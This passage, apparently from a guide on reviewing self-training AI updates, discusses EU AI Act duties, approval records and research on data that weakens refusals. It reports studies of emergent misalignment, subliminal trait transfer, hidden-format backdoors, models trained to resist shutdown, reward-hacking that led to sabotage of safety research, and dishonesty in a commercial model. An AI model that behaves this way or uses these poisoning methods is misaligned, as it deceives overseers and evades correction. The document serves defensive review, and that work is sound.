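Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs through a feedback loop. Self-training deliberately creates a feedback loop, since the model's outputs become its training data. The article also requires measures against poisoned training data where appropriate. A provider could try to meet both duties with automatic filters, because Article 15 does not require human review of the data.

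Article 14 requires human oversight, but only while a system is in use. The people in charge must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. A company could meet these requirements while its model retrained itself every night without anyone's approval. The article's strictest rule is a more useful pattern for approving updates. In most uses of remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A release board could likewise ask for two separate confirmations in full review.

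The EU has postponed much of this. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* says the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on July 27, 2026, less than a week before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI inside regulated products. Articles 14 and 15 are in section 2, so they apply from those dates. Article 43 is in section 5, which was not postponed, but the assessment it governs tests compliance with section 2, so in practice its exemption for planned changes will matter little before the same dates.

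### What an approval must name

Whatever class an update belongs to, the approval has to apply to the update that runs. After the reviewers finish, a script may remove duplicates, the agent may generate the data again, or the training program may start from a newer checkpoint. Even without bad intent, any of these changes can result in an update that the reviewers never saw. To prevent this, the approval should name five things.

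The generating checkpoint is the model that wrote the data. Reviewers need to know which checkpoint this was because of subliminal learning, and because a fault found in it later casts doubt on everything it wrote.

The prompt and context are the instructions that model received and the material it had in view. A reviewer will read 500 confident answers differently if the prompt called for confident answers without qualifications. The reviewer can also see outside text that influenced the data without appearing in it.

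The dataset needs a fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a different one. With a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. The program should calculate the fingerprint after all filtering, from the final file that the model will train on. A matching fingerprint proves only that the file is the one people approved, and they may have missed problems in it.

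The training settings include the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, the parts of each example that count towards training, and the random seed. In SEAL's puzzle experiment, the self-edit consisted entirely of settings.

The starting weights are the checkpoint that the training will change, which may or may not be the one that generated the data. The same data can affect two checkpoints differently, so approval for one should not carry over to its successor.

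Even with all five fixed, the approval cannot specify the exact model that training will produce. Parallel hardware may add numbers in a slightly different order on each run, and the rounding errors can change the weights slightly. This is a practical reason to keep permission to train, which specifies the inputs, separate from permission to deploy, which identifies the tested candidate by its fingerprint.

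### A sample record

If the agent in the kelp experiment had had to ask for approval first, the record might look like this. The values are invented and the fingerprints are shortened.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Teach kelp to the query application. With the manual in the prompt, the model gets 61% of test queries right; the target is 95% |
| Class | Full review, because the data draws on users' requests |
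| Generating checkpoint | Model 14, fingerprint 7c1e…a90b |
| Prompt and context | Prompt file, 52d8…11f3; kelp manual, b604…9e2d; 150 user requests with personal details removed, 0fa7…c358 |
| Dataset | 400 requests with their kelp commands, after reviewers removed six; fingerprint e3f7…486c |
| Training settings | Adapter only; learning rate 0.0001; two passes; training on the commands, not the requests; seed 11 |
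| Starting weights | Model 14, fingerprint 7c1e…a90b |
| Reviewers | Two named people, neither of whom wrote the prompt; both read every example |
| Permission to train | One run in the isolated area, within seven days |
| Permission to deploy | Pending. Requires 95% on 200 held-out queries, no losses on the refusal tests and the fingerprint of the tested adapter. Query application only |

The purpose entry explains why a note would not be enough, so reviewers don't have to argue about whether to train at all. The strictest criterion determines the update's class. The adapter is detachable and serves one application, but 150 of the source texts came from users, which is enough to require full review.

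Before the run begins, the training program recalculates the fingerprints and compares them with the record. If the agent has corrected one misspelled command since the review, the dataset no longer matches and the run stops. The reviewers can then compare the two files, see the single change and approve the new version in a minute. This is a small nuisance, but without the check the agent could also replace all 400 examples after the review.

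If Model 15 goes into service during the week, the approval still covers a run on Model 14, but it doesn't cover attaching the adapter to Model 15. The team has to test that combination and request permission to deploy it. As a final check, the release system compares the adapter it is about to load with the one the engineers tested.

If an update has no training data, the record needs another entry in place of the dataset. For direct weight edits like those in Fan and colleagues' experiments, the record should include fingerprints of the editing program and the practice problems. The program makes the same changes every time it runs on the same weights, so the board could also ask for the edited model's fingerprint before granting any permission to deploy it.

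## Know how harmless-looking data changes behavior

Data that people have read and approved can still cause side effects, even if it contains nothing false, offensive or visibly out of place. In the best-documented case, training on ordinary tasks can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests.

### Ordinary training weakens refusals

Developers usually wait until late in training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and further fine-tuning changes the same weights. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model on popular collections of everyday instructions and answers. Although nobody designed these collections to cause harm, both models complied with harmful requests more often afterwards.

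Self-training can do the same. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examined models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model invents coding tasks and then solves them, with no training examples from people. A Python interpreter checks the work, and the model earns rewards for setting tasks it can learn from and for solving them correctly. The table shows how four models responded to harmful requests before and after this training. The first two columns give the share of safe responses, and the last gives the share of requests for malicious code that the model refused.

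| Model | HarmBench | SALAD-Bench | Malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion weights | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | Not tested |
| General, 14 billion weights | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | Not tested |
| Coding, 7 billion weights | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coding, 14 billion weights | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000 requests, so chance is unlikely to explain drops of 6 to 9 points. HarmBench has only 400, and the smallest drop there is 18 requests. The most striking change is on malicious code, where the smaller coding model refused 50 of 160 requests before training and one afterwards.

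These models already had weak protections, so the figures can't be used to predict how much protection a commercial model with heavier safety training would lose. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of self-generated tasks from that of coding practice in general. This second limitation matters less to a reviewer, because a proposal to self-train on coding tasks includes both.

Shao and colleagues found that safety declined even when the self-generated data contained no explicitly unsafe material for a reviewer to find. They tested the model every ten steps over 200 steps of training and saw a gradual decline. A likely reason is that every example rewards finishing the task and none shows a case in which the model should refuse. Reviewers can therefore check whether a dataset contains any refusals and whether the proposal includes safety training afterwards. Such training helps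 only partly. For the smaller general model, it raised the HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, below the original 64%.

SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, trains on tasks it generates from its own recent failures. After this training, it was more likely to follow harmful instructions and click on phishing sites. The share of risky test tasks in which it completed the unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. That share rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing sites but fell on tasks involving CAPTCHAs. Part of the overall increase could come from the agent getting better at finishing tasks in general, including unsafe ones. But Shao and colleagues also found that the agent intended to do something unsafe more often in most categories.

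### Losing refusals without changing the weights

The same paper has separate results for agents that store what they learn as text. Their weights stay frozen, so these results apply to updates to notes and memory.

Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through three rounds of real software problems and summarize the strategies that worked. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, which initially refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code. With its own strategies in the context window, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working malicious code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. A reviewer would have had little reason to expect strategies learned from fixing bugs to affect refusals. When the researchers told the agent to treat the strategies as references and decide for itself, the refusal rate rose to 66.9%.

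Another experiment gave seven leading models a history of past actions and the feedback each had earned, then a new request. The 40 cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one, a medical assistant offered reassurance and deep breathing to a user who had been shot. No model chose a harmful action in any case without the history, but with it, top models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in more than 60% of cases. The researchers wrote the histories themselves, so the figure shows how easily models adopt a bad shortcut but gives little evidence of how often real histories contain one.

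A simulation of 100 customer-service conversations shows how such a shortcut can develop. The agent behaved steadily until about the sixtieth conversation, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with good ratings. The entry in its memory was accurate and polite. Schemes like *The Digital Apprentice* later fine-tune the model on feedback stored in memory, so one such entry could also end up in the weights.

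Even a change to the program around a model can weaken refusals. An automatic search for a better coding workflow produced one that generates three answers and combines them. Shao and colleagues say the workflow looks innocuous, but refusals of requests for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step tended to pick detailed answers, and malicious code is more harmful when it is detailed than when it is only a sketch.

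### A narrow flaw can spread

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave people when asked about unrelated matters. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

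Betley, Tan and colleagues also trained a model on data in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. That model showed no broad change in behavior. A reviewer who looked only at the code could not tell the two datasets apart, because they differ in whether the answer gives users what they wanted or exposes them to a danger they don't know about. Reviewers therefore need to read each answer together with its request.

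Many reviewers would stop 6,000 examples of insecure code anyway, but they would find much less to object to in the data from a later experiment. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for birds. A reviewer who checked the names against an old bird guide would have found them accurate. After training, the model sometimes behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and named the telegraph as a major recent invention.

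One explanation is persona selection. A language model learns to imitate many kinds of writers during early training, and fine-tuning shifts which of them it imitates. Old bird names suggest a writer from the past, and hidden security holes suggest a writer who wishes the reader harm. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists other explanations, including ordinary learning from the data and the geometry of a model's internal states, and none is settled. But persona selection is still of practical use to reviewers, who can ask what kind of person would write all of the examples in a dataset.

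Asking that question will not catch everything. Ye and colleagues searched automatically for datasets that read like normal training data but produce one of eight unrelated behaviors, such as resisting shutdown or threatening the user. They collected 6,575 such datasets, each with about 150 examples. One consists of everyday questions that have nothing to do with distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. A person could easily read a whole dataset of that size, but machine learning researchers who saw a selection predicted the side effects only a little better than chance.

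The search was designed to find such data, so the size of the collection doesn't show how often ordinary data has side effects. Many of the effects are modest, and some disappear when the training is repeated. But the effects often carry over to other models. Ye and colleagues searched with a model of 1.7 billion weights and then trained five other models from two families on every dataset. The behavior became more common in all five models for 72% of the datasets, and for 53% of those whose effects were hardest for AI auditors to predict.

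Most of the datasets also caused more than one of the eight behaviors. A reviewer who correctly predicts one side effect may still miss another, so finding one plausible problem doesn't complete the review.

### The business training in Claude Opus 4.7

At least one side effect of this kind has reached a commercial model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the previous model, Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in standing up to adversarial agents. Anthropic discovered that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8. The *System Card* refers to the cause only as "training" and doesn't say when Anthropic discovered the problem. Ye and colleagues describe the cause as a dataset and say Anthropic discovered the problem after releasing Opus 4.7.

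The training also appears to have done what Anthropic wanted. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. At the next-highest setting, the gap was smaller, $7,971 against $5,787. Opus 4.8 did not repeat Opus 4.7's misconduct in the simulation, but scammers fooled it more easily and it negotiated worse deals.

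A reviewer would have had good reasons to approve this training, since few people would object to a model that negotiates well and resists fraud. In hindsight, practice in bargaining with untrustworthy partners may also have rewarded bluffing, and the habit may have spread, but Anthropic has not confirmed this explanation. It is more useful to ask, before approving such training, which undesirable habits would also help a model succeed at the tasks, and to test for those.

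### A preference hidden in numbers

In each of these cases, the side effect has some connection to the data, though it may be hard to see beforehand. Subliminal learning is stranger because the data can be about something unrelated to the side effect.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a "student" model on data written by a "teacher" model. In the best-known experiment, the teacher was told to love owls and asked to continue sequences of numbers. Software removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers. The student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, trained on those lists. It then chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before when asked for its favorite animal, according to a summary in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026).

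The same method can transmit worse traits. Cloud and colleagues also used a teacher that earlier fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. They removed numbers with negative associations from its sequences, but the student still became misaligned. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026. According to Nature Asia, the researchers acknowledge that the mechanism is unclear and that favorite animals and trees are simple traits. They do not yet know how more complex traits might pass between models.

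Nobody could find the preference by reading the numbers more carefully, because the choice between 412 and 417 in a random sequence means nothing to a person. Other researchers traced the signal to the few places where a teacher with the preference picks a different number from a teacher without it. When they left those places out of training, the effect disappeared.

### Why shared weights matter

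Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning only when teacher and student shared the same base model, and they proved a theorem that helps explain why. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) summarize the theorem in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*. If both models start from the same weights and training then changes the teacher's weights slightly, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about.

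A simplified case shows the reasoning. Let d be the small change in the teacher's weights. On any given input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by approximately J d, where J is a matrix describing how the output responds to each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference between the outputs changes the student's weights by

s = η Jᵀ J d

where η is a small positive number, the step size. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

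s · d = η ‖J d‖²

The right-hand side is a positive number times a squared length, so it cannot be negative. The subject of the training data affects J and therefore the size of the overlap, but it can't reverse the direction. Code, recipes and lists of numbers can all move the student the same way. If the models start from different weights, they respond differently to changes in those weights, and the argument no longer holds.

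The theorem covers only one very small training step and doesn't establish how large the effect will be, whereas real fine-tuning takes many steps on sampled text. It also doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, because the teacher in that experiment got its preference from a prompt and had the same weights as the student. To explain that result, Egan and colleagues point to research in which a steering vector, a fixed shift in a model's internal activity, closely approximates the student's change in preference. A prompt can cause such a shift without changing any weights, and training on the resulting text can then make the shift permanent.

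Egan and colleagues also produced subliminal learning in seven new kinds of task, so the effect extends beyond number sequences. They mainly aimed to develop a method for identifying an unknown trait from the changes in a student model's weights.

### Paraphrases that carry the opposite message

Self-edits are unlikely to be number sequences, but SEAL's are close to paraphrases. Gisler and colleagues tested whether paraphrases that keep the original meaning can transmit a preference.

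Gisler and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences many times. Some sets of sentences had nothing to do with animals. Others criticized the animal, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and software discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1. For the unrelated sentences, the software also removed any paraphrase that contained a word associated with the animal. A fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano then trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The researchers compared this copy with one trained on paraphrases that the same model wrote without the instruction.

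| Animal | Increase in preference, unrelated sentences | Increase in preference, critical sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points | 18.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points | 12.8 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 points | Not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 points | Not tested |

The student model's preference for dolphins rose by 18 points after training on thousands of faithful paraphrases of text about how unpleasant they are. A third model checked whether the paraphrases had softened the criticism. People inspected the ones it flagged and confirmed seven cases for dolphins, about 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases checked, which is unlikely to account for the increase. But no human checked the paraphrases as a whole, so small differences in meaning may have survived.

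The effect was strong for two animals and weak or absent for three, and the experiment used one small model. Still, text that argued against a bias gave no protection in this experiment when the biased model wrote it, so a reviewer who suspects a bias may not be able to correct it by adding or keeping such text. Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking where data came from and testing the model that wrote it may work where inspecting the content fails.

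### How fragile the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, dispute how much these results show. They repeated the number-sequence experiment with open models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B, and varied the rank of the adapter, which determines how many weights it has. Each preference transferred most strongly at a particular rank, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and less strongly with smaller or larger adapters. When they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, the effect disappeared.

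The system prompt mattered just as much. Qwen models come with a default system prompt, an instruction placed before every conversation, which identifies the model as Qwen. In one test, the student was trained and questioned with this prompt in place, and it chose wolves 50.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% before training. It chose wolves only 12.9% of the time when questioned with an empty prompt, and 19.9% with a prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. Turning the adapter off at just the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

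Some preferences and some models showed no effect. Nief and colleagues found none in Llama 3.1, and none in Qwen for dolphins, the animal with the strongest effect in the paraphrase experiment. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not examine the conditions behind the strongest published results, including those of Gisler and colleagues.

These findings are good evidence that data from a flawed model does not reliably pass on the flaw. They are less reassuring about self-updates, which may well use adapters, as SEAL's trial updates do. A company also has good reason to train with the same system prompt that its product uses, and the effect was strongest when the prompts matched. For the same reason, a test under a different prompt could easily miss a trait that appears in use.

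The evidence on whether traits transfer between model families is mixed. Gisler and colleagues cite one experiment in which a trait passed between different base models, but hints of the trait remained in the text despite filtering, so a reader or another filter might have caught them. Using an unrelated model to write the training data would probably reduce the risk of subliminal learning, but it would do little to prevent side effects that come from the content of the data. Many of those side effects occurred across model families in the collection by Ye and colleagues.

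### What a model can pass to itself

In self-training the writer and the learner usually share weights, which is the favorable condition for subliminal learning. But a model that is identical to its student has nothing to pass on. In the simplified case above, d is then zero, and so is the pull. A similar result holds for text that a model samples at random from its own normal output:

Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = 0

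Here p(y) is the probability that the model writes the text y, ∇ log p(y) is the change in the weights that would make y more likely, and the sum covers every possible text. If the model starts training on a random sample of its own text, with the same prompt in place, the weight changes from different texts cancel on average, leaving only the effect of chance differences in the sample.

Transfer therefore requires some difference between the model that writes the data and the model that learns from it. This is inferred from the mathematics and experiments above and hasn't been tested on self-updating systems. In the closest test, a control by Gisler and colleagues, GPT-4.1 nano paraphrased the critical sentences without being told to love anything, and a copy of it was trained on the result. The copy's preference for dolphins went from 31.8% to 34.4%, and its preference for eagles from 14.0%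 to 13.5%. Neither change was statistically significant. The control measured only two preferences in one model, so it can't rule out changes elsewhere.

Real self-updates differ from this neutral case in several ways, most obviously in the prompt. A model may write its training data under instructions to sound confident, please the customer or play a role, and then train on the data without those instructions. Even if a reviewer deletes every line that sounds overconfident, the paraphrase experiment suggests that some of the tendency could remain in the rest. Web pages and anything else in the model's context when it wrote the data could have a similar lasting influence.

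This is a reason to test both the data and the model that wrote it, with the model's prompt and context in place. If the model flatters users or hides its mistakes under that prompt, a reviewer can justifiably send the proposal back even though every example looks clean. A neutral prompt that asks only for accurate questions and answers also gives the model fewer traits to pass on through the data.

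SEAL also trains only on rewarded self-edits, so its data no longer matches the model's normal output. The updates therefore don't cancel out, and training moves the model towards whatever earned the reward. Absolute-Zero likewise trains a model on its own work and rewards success, and its models lost some of their refusals without an outside teacher. A reviewer who has ruled out subliminal learning still has to consider what kinds of output the selection favored.

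The model that generates the training data and the model trained on it may also be different checkpoints. Suppose a team finds that Model 14 has begun to flatter users and goes back to Model 12. The team still has several hundred product questions with answers that Model 14 wrote, all accurate and free of flattery. Model 12 shares most of its history with Model 14, and the flattery is part of what separates them, so training Model 12 on those answers could bring back some of the flattery. The team can find the answers using its record of which checkpoint generated them, and having Model 12 write new ones takes little effort.

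## Read the data: what people can and cannot predict from it

Ye and colleagues collected thousands of ordinary-looking datasets with unexpected effects, then tested whether people could predict those effects by reading the data. They recruited 25 machine learning researchers, most of them at PhD level. Each researcher read nine datasets and, for each one, predicted which of eight behaviors a model trained on it would show. The behaviors included resisting shutdown, threatening the user, acting distressed and talking as if it were the nineteenth century.

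Eight of the nine datasets came from the collection. The ninth was an attention check whose examples openly showed one of the behaviors. Ye and colleagues excluded the four people who got it wrong, which left 21 participants and 168 predictions.

The datasets usually had about 150 examples. Participants first saw ten of them in random order, and could open the rest, search the dataset and take notes. The answer options appeared after 45 seconds. Participants spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset and looked beyond the first ten examples in 35% of trials.

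The study used 64 datasets, eight for each behavior, ranging from easy to hard. Three AI models had already tried to guess the behavior behind every dataset in the collection. For each behavior, Ye and colleagues chose two datasets that all three models had guessed correctly, two that two models had, two that one model had and two that no model had. They also varied how natural the data looked.

| | Any behavior the dataset caused | Only the behavior the dataset was meant to cause |
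|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 49.6% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 62.5% | 20.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The study originally scored a prediction as correct only if it named the intended behavior. Ye and colleagues then found that every dataset caused at least one other behavior too, so they changed the scoring to accept any of them. The researchers beat chance by 12.9 points under the original scoring and 8.3 points under the revised scoring. The 95% intervals around those margins are about 14 points wide, so the advantage is probably real but may be small.

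Of the 64 datasets, 43 made the model more likely to resist shutdown, so someone who always predicted this without reading the data would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than the researchers were. GPT-5.6 Sol also gained from giving this answer often, but it named the intended behavior in 57% of trials, which it could not have done by repeating one answer.

Ye and colleagues think the shutdown result occurs because training makes the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it used to answer with disclaimers or stock refusals. In a later sample of 540 datasets from an expanded collection, more than half also made the model more likely to endorse users' delusions. Some behaviors become more common after many kinds of training, so a reviewer will often learn more from the side effects of earlier updates than from spending more time on the new data.

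Participants rated their confidence on a six-point scale. Their accuracy rose with confidence, but most answers were at the level of an educated guess. They did worse when the data looked more natural, scoring 22 points above chance on the least natural datasets and 7 points above chance on the most natural.

### How far the result applies to real reviews

The participants had an important advantage over real reviewers because they knew that every dataset had a side effect and that it was on the list. A reviewer has to think of possible side effects without a list, and there may be none. The study included no harmless datasets, so it couldn't measure how often readers would raise false alarms. Excluding the four people who failed the attention check may also have raised the score slightly compared with real review boards, which have inattentive members.

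This data was harder to predict from than usual because it came from an automated search for effects that readers would not expect. An ordinary update may have side effects that are easier to foresee, or none worth mentioning. Participants also worked quickly and could not question the model that wrote the data.

These biases have opposite effects and nobody has measured either, so 63% is not an estimate of how well a review board would do. The study is still a good reason not to treat "I read it and saw nothing wrong" as strong evidence that an update is safe, especially when the data looks normal.

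An older, smaller survey suggests the same thing. Before other people knew that training on insecure code could make a model broadly misaligned, the *Emergent Misalignment* team asked people to predict the outcome. Owain Evans, a member of that team, told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that the people in this "little survey" did not expect it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a later study by other researchers, also notes that the experts surveyed found the result highly unexpected. Asking people beforehand was good practice, because results tend to seem obvious once they are known. But the survey can't show how often people predict such results correctly, because it covered only one finding, which became famous partly because it was surprising.

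Careful screening doesn't solve the problem either. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), human annotators and language models removed any training examples that seemed related to a particular bias. Training on the remaining examples still shifted the model's preferences much more than training on normal data did.

### Effects that depend on the whole dataset

Someone who judges examples one at a time can miss a pattern that appears only when the examples are read together. Evans described an experiment with 90 harmless facts about a person's tastes and life, such as a favorite composer. Each fact fits many people, but together they fit Adolf Hitler. A model trained on them gave its name as Hitler and expressed his political views, although the data contained no politics. About 70 of the facts were enough to produce this result.

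Someone who read all 90 together might well recognize Hitler. The same method worked with early US presidents, whom fewer readers would recognize. A language model may also have been trained on text about people no reviewer has heard of.

The researchers also mixed the facts into an ordinary dataset, where they made up 3% of the examples and had slightly different formatting. The model then behaved as Hitler only when a question used that formatting. A random sample of 50 examples from such a dataset would contain one or two of these facts on average, too few to identify the person they describe. A reader who asked why a small group of examples had its own format would have a much better chance of identifying him.

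Even the length of the answers can matter. *Emergent Misalignment* led other researchers to ask how easily such damage can be undone, and in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) a few well-behaved examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. This effect depended largely on differences in length between the answers in the datasets. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning, the models could again go back and forth between misaligned and aligned behavior. A reader comparing individual answers would be unlikely to notice the difference in length, but a word count would show it.

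### Adding more readers

A company might hope to make up for weak predictions by asking more people. Suppose three readers answer a yes-or-no question about an update, each is right 63% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If p is each reader's accuracy, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.63³ + 3 × 0.63² × 0.37 ≈ 0.69

Three readers therefore reach about 69% and five reach 73%. It would take 17 readers to match GPT-5.6 Sol's 86%. These figures are optimistic, because participants chose from eight options and three readers could easily each choose a different one.

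They are also generous because readers tend to miss the same things. Suppose every reader can tell the right answer for the same 26% of datasets and guesses on the rest, with a 50% chance of being right. Each reader still scores 63%, since 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.5 = 0.63. But the majority of three guesses is also right only half the time, so three readers together also score 63%, and adding more would not change the score.

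The results from Ye and colleagues suggest that people and AI models have difficulty with at least some of the same datasets. Participants scored 24 points above chance on the datasets that all three AI models had guessed correctly, but only 5 points above chance on those that all three had missed.

Extra readers are more useful for finding visible faults. If each of three readers independently has a 40% chance of noticing a false statement, there is a 78% chance that at least one will notice it, and that person can show it to the others. A board should therefore let one well-supported objection stop an update, even if the other readers saw nothing wrong. It also helps to choose readers with different knowledge, such as a security engineer, a privacy lawyer and an expert on the subject, because they will probably miss different things.

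### What reading does catch

Many faults are visible in the data, and finding them doesn't require a theory of how training changes a model.

| Fault | What to look for | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | Claims that the source contradicts or does not support | The source, and knowledge of the subject |
| Private information | Names, account numbers, or details that identify someone when combined | The rules on what the model may retain |
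| Copied test answers | Questions or answers that closely match the held-out test | An independent evaluator who can compare them without showing the test to the training team |
| Instructions planted by outsiders | Text addressed to an AI system, or repeated praise for one product | The original web page or message |
| Rewarded shortcuts | Answers that earned a high score without doing the task | The task, the score and the way the software calculated it |
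| Data off the declared subject | Examples that do not serve the purpose in the approval record | The approval record |

Removing these faults can also prevent some of the side effects that readers can't predict. Evans told 80,000 Hours that training a model on just wrong answers to math questions can cause broad misalignment. He also described an Anthropic experiment in which some coding tasks had a loophole that let the model get the score without doing the work. The model learned to cheat and became misaligned in other ways. When the researchers used it on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage their work. A reader who knew nothing about emergent misalignment could still have objected to the cheating.

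In another experiment that Evans described, most of the training data was ordinary recipes, but every recipe with fish or seafood contained a poisonous or harmful ingredient. The trained model gave normal advice when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to make money in the maritime industry. A test without any questions about the sea would not have revealed this. A reader who recognized the poison would know to reject the data, and to use questions about the sea to test any model already trained on it.

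Readers do miss obvious faults, though. The behavior was plainly visible in the attention check's dataset, but four of 25 machine learning researchers still chose the wrong answer.

### A procedure for reading

The reviewer should start with the approval record, including the purpose of the update and the prompt that produced the data. They should then read the final version of the data file, after all automatic processing. In the SEAL experiments with data generated by GPT-4.1, for example, Zweiger and colleagues used software to delete the first line when it looked like filler, such as "Sure, here is the list".

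1. Read a random sample. Software should choose it, so that neither the model nor the team proposing the update can influence which examples people see. The share of faulty examples in the sample gives an estimate for the whole dataset.
2. Read a separate sample of outliers, such as the longest and shortest examples, those with unusual formatting or sources, and those with the highest rewards. Keep the count of faults here apart from the first one, because these examples are not typical. Then look at the dataset as a whole, including the range of lengths, the tone and the number of refusals.
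3. Compare the examples with their source material. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or absent from the source.
4. Write down a prediction before seeing any test results. It should give the expected improvement, the most likely side effects and the reviewer's confidence in each.

Reviewers can confirm that the data is accurate by comparing it with its source, but they can't rule out hidden traits this way. Gisler and colleagues' paraphrases were faithful to the source and still carried hidden traits.

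The written prediction stops reviewers from deciding afterwards that they had expected the result, and it builds a record of which side effects each reviewer tends to foresee. Confidence ratings are worth collecting because experts can be poor at predicting results and still know which of their predictions to trust. In *SciPredict* (2026), experts predicting the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences were right about 20% of the time overall, but their accuracy ranged from 5% on questions they considered infeasible to answer to 80% on those they considered feasible. If reviewers show the same pattern, updates whose effects they predict with little confidence should get more testing.

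### The procedure applied to one self-edit

Zweiger and colleagues print a self-edit that shows what the procedure can find. Its source is a short passage about indigenous people in the Amazon who use remote sensing to protect their land. According to the passage, members of the Trio Tribe in southern Suriname map their ancestral lands with handheld GPS devices and Google Earth, and most tribes in the Amazon lack clearly defined boundaries, which makes their land an easier target for businesses.

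After two rounds of reward training, the model wrote ten statements about this passage. A reviewer can read all ten, though sampling would matter in SEAL's 200-passage experiment. In the single-passage experiment, software made each line of the list a separate training document, so each line has to make sense by itself.

Comparing the ten statements with the source passage is the most useful step here. Three repeat the passage's points about remote sensing, mapping and land claims. Three others name cattle ranching, illegal mining, and roads and dams as threats to the rainforest, none of which appear in the passage. The remaining four are general remarks, such as that the rainforest is important for biodiversity. The prompt was to give implications that follow "directly or indirectly" from the passage, so the model had some freedom, but seven of the ten statements come from its own memory.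 Those seven are plausible, and a reviewer could accept them, ask for a source, or delete them as outside the purpose of the update.

The previous round produced a worse line, which recommended "clearing of boundaries" as a way to keep businesses from targeting indigenous land. The phrase probably means making the boundaries clear, but it can be read as advice to remove them, the opposite of what the passage implies. None of the three test questions printed with the example is about boundaries, so the reward would not have penalized the mistake. A person comparing the line with the passage could correct it in seconds.

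For the last step, the reviewer might write that answers about remote sensing will improve (fairly confident), that the model may bring up mining and ranching when asked about this passage (not very confident), and that it may argue for conservation without being asked (a guess). Each prediction can be tested, and the third would matter more if hundreds of other self-edits had the same slant.

Even the intended effect would have been hard to predict from the self-edit. One test question asked which tribe uses GPS devices to map its land, and none of the self-edit's ten statements names the tribe. Earlier versions of the model had answered with the Kayapo and the Yanomami, two other Amazonian peoples. The version trained on the ten statements and the passage itself, which contains the name, correctly answered the Trio. A reviewer with only the self-edit would have had good reason to predict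 a wrong answer.

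## Screen the data with other models and statistical tools

A reviewer who has written down a prediction can compare it with one from a program. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built such a program and measured how well it predicts. The program takes a model, a dataset and a bad behavior, such as flattery or deception, and estimates the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make the behavior more common.

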